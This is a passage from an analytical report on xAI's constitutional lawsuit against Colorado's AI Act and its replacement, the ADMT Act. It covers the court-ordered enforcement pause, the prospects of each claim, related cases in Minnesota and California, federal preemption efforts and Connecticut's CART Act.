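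According to the court docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, xAI and Weiser filed a joint motion on 24 April that included an agreement to suspend enforcement. The Justice Department filed another version after it joined the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted that version on 27 April. The pause that began as an agreement is therefore now a court order, and Weiser cannot end it on his own. Chung found that a pause would save the parties money, would not harm anyone else and was in the public interest. He did not assess xAI's constitutional claims.

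The order also prevents Weiser from opening investigations. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the pause as protecting only xAI, but Chung's order covers "alleged violations" of the Act without limiting them to one company. The order also covers any law enacted in the same legislative session to replace or amend the Act, which almost certainly includes the ADMT Act. The Chatbot Safety Act is a separate law, so the attorney general can probably enforce it from 1 January 2027.

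Besides delaying enforcement, the order protects violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. If the court ruled on 1 April 2027, protection would last until 15 April. An employer that missed the 31 March deadline for its 180 rejection notices could argue that the state may never sue over them. The attorney general could respond that the violation continued after 15 April because the employer still had not sent the notices.

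Weiser's successor takes office in January and will inherit the restriction, because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity.

### The case since the repeal

The suit is still paused. As of 16 November, the docket listed no dismissal, no amended complaint and no answer from the state. The only activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

xAI's complaint is still about the 2024 Act, which remains on the statute book until the repeal takes effect on 1 January. After that, a court would have little reason to rule on it. National Law Review considers many of the claims moot already, because the ADMT Act has no duties on algorithmic discrimination.

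To challenge the new law, xAI would need to amend its complaint. Chung gave the company 28 days from the "final adoption" of the state's rules to request a preliminary injunction and, if necessary, file an amended complaint. The Colorado Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November, so the deadline would be 17 December. But the rules were not final in early December, so xAI could argue that the 28 days have not started.

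The order does not specify what happens if xAI files nothing. The pause depends on a ruling that would then never come, so the attorney general would probably have to ask the court to end the pause.

### Which claims could succeed against the ADMT Act

The equal-protection claim has lost most of its basis, because the ADMT Act contains neither the duty to prevent discrimination nor the diversity exemption. Domenico let the Justice Department join the case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that gives the federal government a right to intervene in equal-protection cases. If xAI drops that claim, the department may need another basis for staying, though it could still file a brief supporting the company.

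xAI's main free-speech claim is much weaker too, since the new act does not require a developer to change what its model produces.

xAI's claim about compelled disclosure probably has the best chance of success. Developers must still describe their systems' limitations, categories of training data and "known harmful or inappropriate uses". xAI cites a 2025 decision in which a judge of the same federal court applied strict scrutiny to another Colorado disclosure law. That case concerned warnings to young people on social media, whereas the ADMT Act mainly requires technical documents for business customers. A list of data categories is also more factual than an account of how a company manages discrimination. Deciding which uses are "inappropriate" takes more judgement, so xAI might succeed against that requirement and lose on the others.

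Simpson reports in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued California's attorney general in late 2025, over a law on training data transparency. A ruling in that case would not bind a Colorado court, but it could provide some guidance because the issues overlap.

Vagueness is harder to argue against the ADMT Act, which drops the phrase "historical discrimination" and whose central term, "materially influence", has a definition and detailed rules. xAI could point out that the department proposed two different standards in August and widened its presumption in November, which suggests that the term's meaning is not obvious. But a law can have difficult borderline cases without being unconstitutionally vague. xAI's objection to "harmful or inappropriate" applies equally to the new act, which repeats the phrase.

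The commerce claims are weaker in one respect and possibly stronger in another. Writing documents costs far less than retraining Grok, so it is harder to argue that the burdens clearly exceed the benefits. But the ADMT Act still protects Colorado residents without clearly requiring that the decision be made in Colorado. The example of the out-of-state clinic may even be stronger now, because the new act exempts most health-care providers only if they operate from a location in Colorado. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that treat businesses from other states worse than local ones. A telehealth company outside Colorado would be better placed than xAI to make this argument, because it would be the one denied the exemption.

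xAI would also have to show that the new act applies to it. Its consumer terms forbid using Grok for important decisions about employment, credit or housing, but its business terms do not expressly do so. xAI told the court that it was gaining business customers who would use Grok to help with decisions on lending, insurance and housing. If it sells Grok for those purposes, it probably counts as a developer.

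Even a complete victory for xAI might leave much of the ADMT Act in place. The company, which says it is not a deployer, challenged only the duties of developers. Employers could still have to send notices, correct data and offer human reviews, although this would be harder without documents from their vendors.

### Federal agencies and the two states

The Commerce Department's evaluation of state AI laws was due by 11 March 2026. In May, Jenner & Block reported that the department had still not published it. Until the department does, the order's limits on broadband money cannot apply to any state, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline does not start.

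Soon after Trump signed the order, Weiser announced that he would challenge it if the administration tried to withhold federal money from Colorado over the 2024 Act. The repeal of that Act makes such a dispute less likely, because federal officials would now need to object to something in the ADMT Act instead.

The administration nevertheless kept citing the old law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes a federal proposal, made two months after Polis signed the repeal, that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Objections to that ban do not easily apply to the new law, which is about notices and corrections.

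The Justice Department has also supported xAI in Minnesota, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Minnesota banned technology that adds realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. On 4 September the judge refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed. The judge also found no irreparable harm but did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed.

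xAI obtained the protection in Colorado by agreement that the Minnesota judge refused to grant. It sued well before the 2024 Act's start date, so delay should be less of a problem if it asks for an injunction in Colorado. It would still have to show irreparable harm, which is harder when the law requires only documents.

None of these lawsuits concerns Connecticut's CART Act. The Minnesota case is still relevant because it shows that the Justice Department is willing to oppose a law against a specific harm, as well as broad rules on discrimination. If the task force challenged the CART Act, it could argue that the rules on chatbots' conversations with minors restrict speech, or that the requirements to notify job applicants and mark AI-generated images compel speech. The argument that a law forces companies to alter truthful outputs would be less useful, since the CART Act does not require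 private employers or developers to correct differences between groups.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress could override state laws much more directly. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In spring 2026 Jenner & Block noted that attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws had failed so far.

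The White House tried again on 20 March 2026 with a framework for national legislation. xAI's complaint quotes the White House's argument that the policy can succeed only if it is "applied uniformly across the United States". The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies that Colorado's duties would begin on 1 January.

Technology groups made the same argument for uniform rules in the Colorado case. NetChoice supported xAI and objected that Colorado would regulate developers with no presence in the state if their systems affected a single resident. In October, Crenshaw complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado's draft rules differed unnecessarily from similar federal and state rules.

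In June 2024 Polis, Weiser and Senator Rodriguez said they hoped Colorado's law would encourage a national framework and did not want it to become one of 50 different state laws. Polis and Weiser later disagreed about the moratorium, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them with national rules.

If Congress passed a preemption statute with the child safety exception that the December order proposes, Connecticut could lose its notices for job applicants but keep its chatbot rules for minors. Colorado would probably have more to lose, because the ADMT Act consists almost entirely of rules on decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters.

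### Whether the states defied the order or gave way

Both states passed AI laws despite Trump's threats to sue states and withhold money, but Colorado's new law is much weaker than the 2024 Act he criticised. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* attributes the effort to replace that Act partly to pressure from the administration. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state shifted its focus from the technology to real-world outcomes. That seems too generous, since it was the 2024 Act that required companies to prevent discriminatory outcomes.

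Colorado clearly retreated, but the dates suggest that most of the pressure came from within the state.

| Date | In the states | Federal government and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Polis signs the 2024 Act and warns of a "patchwork" of state rules | – |
| 5 May 2025 | Polis, Weiser and others ask legislators to delay the Act until January 2027 | – |
| 5 August 2025 | Weiser calls the Act "really problematic" | – |
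| October 2025 | Polis convenes the working group | – |
| 11 December 2025 | – | Trump signs the order |
| 17 March 2026 | The working group proposes dropping the duty to prevent discrimination | – |
| 9 April 2026 | – | xAI sues |
| 24 April 2026 | Weiser agrees to pause enforcement | The Justice Department joins the suit |
| 1 May 2026 | Colorado's replacement bill appears; Connecticut's House passes SB 5 | – |

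xAI itself provides much of this evidence. It quotes the early criticism by Colorado's officials to show that the Act was flawed, but the same quotations show that they wanted to change it long before Trump's order. In the signing statement, Polis had already objected that the Act regulated the results of AI systems "regardless of intent", which is close to what the Justice Department argued two years later. The officials' request in 2025 for a delay until January 2027 also matches the date on which the ADMT Act takes effect.

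Federal pressure may still have helped the bill pass, as Rodriguez acknowledged. But the lawsuit probably had little effect on the bill's contents, since the March proposal already included the main concessions.

Weiser agreed not to enforce the 2024 Act but promised to fight any attempt to punish the state for it.

Connecticut's law is easier than Colorado's to interpret as defiance of the federal government. Its House passed SB 5 a week after the Justice Department joined the suit against Colorado, and Lamont presented the law as a response to federal inaction. However, he had resisted a broader bill months before Trump's order, and the order proposes to leave child safety, his main concern in 2026, to the states.
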